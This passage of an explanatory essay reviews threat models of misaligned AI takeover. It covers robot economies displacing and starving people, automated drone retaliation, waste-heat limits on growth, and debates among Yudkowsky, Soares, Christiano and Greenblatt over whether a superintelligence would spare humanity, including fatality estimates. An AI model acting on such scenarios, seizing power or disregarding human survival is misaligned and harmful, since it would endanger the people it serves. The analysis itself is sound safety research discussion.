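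Critch and Tsimerman describe how this could happen without anyone plotting it. In their story, robots become common and win legal rights. They take over most jobs and soon do most of the buying, so industry serves them. Landowners find that solar panels and machinery earn more than crops, and food becomes scarce. Some regions also become too polluted for people, which doesn't affect the robots. People protest, but they no longer have any economic or political power, and most starve within a few years.

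In the story, humanoid robots are commonplace from 2027, though they are still rare in late 2026. Its label, "unintentional omnicide", also understates the hostility involved, because the machines kill the people who rebel. Starvation alone would be slow and visible. It could kill nearly everyone only if people had already lost the power to reserve land for food, and if the machines or their owners were willing to use force against those who tried to take land back.

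Mass death could also follow if countries stopped needing one another. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, automation lets each country produce almost everything at home. As trade shrinks, governments care less about keeping the peace, and they program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival breaches a set limit. One small violation then sets off a chain of attacks that kills almost everyone. Trade is an imperfect safeguard, though. The European powers traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914.

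Rapid growth could make the planet uninhabitable even if nobody wanted the land. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming this causes, separately from any greenhouse effect:

Warming = T × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T is Earth's average surface temperature, about 288 degrees above absolute zero. Q is the waste heat per square metre, now about 0.04 watts. A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre. The next table applies the formula to repeated doublings of energy use.

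| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Extra warming | Years at 1% growth a year | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4°C | 350 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 3°C | 560 | 8 |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C | 700 | 10 |
| 12 | 164 | 40°C | 840 | 12 |

Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grew by about 1 percent a year, a planet like Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. If it doubled every year, as output does in Binder's fastest estimates, the same change would take little more than a decade. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out many of the ways the climate responds to heat. Growth might also slow, or industry might use energy more efficiently or move into space.

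Solar power would cause less warming, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have heated the ground anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's method, panels that reflect 10 percent of the light add about a fifth as much heat as other sources do for the same energy. But to supply the energy in the table's ten-doubling row, panels would have to cover at least 13 percent of Earth's surface, equal to almost half of its land, even if they turned all the light they absorbed into electricity. An economy that used solar power to avoid overheating the planet would compete much more directly with farms for land.

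### What it would cost to spare people

An economy that could cover the farms with machinery could also afford to leave some of them alone. Suppose it costs $2,000 a year to keep one person alive, or $16 trillion for eight billion people. World output is about $106 trillion a year, so this would take 15 percent of it today. As output grows, the share shrinks:

Share of output = yearly cost of supporting people ÷ (today's output × 2^n)

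Here n is the number of times output has doubled. The formula treats the cost as constant, but competition for land and energy could push it up. The last column of the table therefore shows what happens if the cost doubles each time output quadruples.

| Doublings of output | Cost per $1 million of output, if needs never get more expensive | Cost per $1 million of output, if needs get more expensive |
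|---|---|---|
| 0 | $151,000 | $151,000 |
| 10 | $147 | $4,700 |
| 20 | $0.14 | $147 |
| 30 | $0.0001 | $4.60 |

Either way, a rich enough machine economy could support everyone with a tiny share of its output. The share would stay at 15 percent only if the cost of meeting people's needs rose as fast as output.

Yudkowsky agrees that keeping people alive would take very little but denies that this makes them safe. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap that let through less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The businessman Bernard Arnault had a fortune of $170 billion, and the same share of it would be $77. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to.

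Human bodies together run on about 800 billion watts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI that wanted people to live could easily keep them alive. (Farming needs much more sunlight than that, because crops turn only a small part of it into food.) Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on his view that nobody knows how to make an AI want people to live. He also doubts that AI will settle for a modest amount of energy, because companies profit from systems that pursue hard problems relentlessly and will keep building them.

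Extreme poverty shows that people often don't pay to help others, even when the cost is relatively small. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used household surveys from 23 countries to estimate the cost of reducing the extreme poverty rate to 1 percent. Extended to the whole world, the cost is about 0.3 percent of output, or $318 billion a year according to Stanford GSB. Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026), in *End of extreme poverty*, call the sum "a rounding error that the world has simply chosen not to correct". About 800 million people were still extremely poor in 2025.

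Poverty fell for decades before that, and 1.1 billion fewer people were extremely poor in 2015 than in 1990. But Kharas and colleagues attribute the earlier progress mainly to economic growth that brought jobs, better wages and more productive farms. Most people who escaped poverty did so because their work became more valuable, and full automation could prevent others from escaping it the same way.

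The comparison has limits, because 0.3 percent is millions of times the share of sunlight that Yudkowsky's superintelligence would give up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues for optimism in a reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in. He thinks the preferences of AI systems will probably be as messy as people's, so many of them might care at least slightly about the civilisation that built them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise predicts that people would lose power but survive, provided that training on human writing leaves AI with some concern for them.

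Soares thinks that training an AI to care even slightly about people is almost as hard as training it to share human values fully. An AI that cared slightly might also care about the wrong thing. People who protect nature often reshape it to suit their own tastes, and an AI that liked something about humans might replace them with creatures it liked better. He adds that people could be a threat even if they were useless, because they might build a second superintelligence that competes with the first. Christiano replies that a powerful AI could guard against that using a trivial share of its resources.

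Ryan Greenblatt estimated these risks in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) seized power, he would expect about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. About 15 points of that 25 percent come from industrial expansion, about 5 from the struggle for power, and about 4 from AI that aims to kill people. Multiplying his estimates by the chance of a takeover gives the overall risk. If a takeover is 20 percent likely, the chance of extinction is about 5 percent and the chance that any particular person dies is about 10 percent.

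Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and his estimate depends heavily on his guess about whether AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance of this at 85 percent, either because AI would care slightly or because others, perhaps including alien civilisations, would reward it. He allows a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that such a motive exists and saves people from industrial expansion. One reader put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with that figure lowers the 70 percent to about 10 percent.

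A small motive to keep people alive might not be enough if several AI systems were competing. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month. The resources lost to that delay would probably be much less than a billionth of all those AI could eventually reach in space. But if each system's industry doubled every year, one that fell a month behind would be about 6 percent smaller than an otherwise equal rival, which could decide a close war. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

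Human governments with automated armies could face the same pressure to take land that people need for food. An enforceable agreement to leave the farmland alone would remove much of that pressure, because neither side would fall behind by complying.
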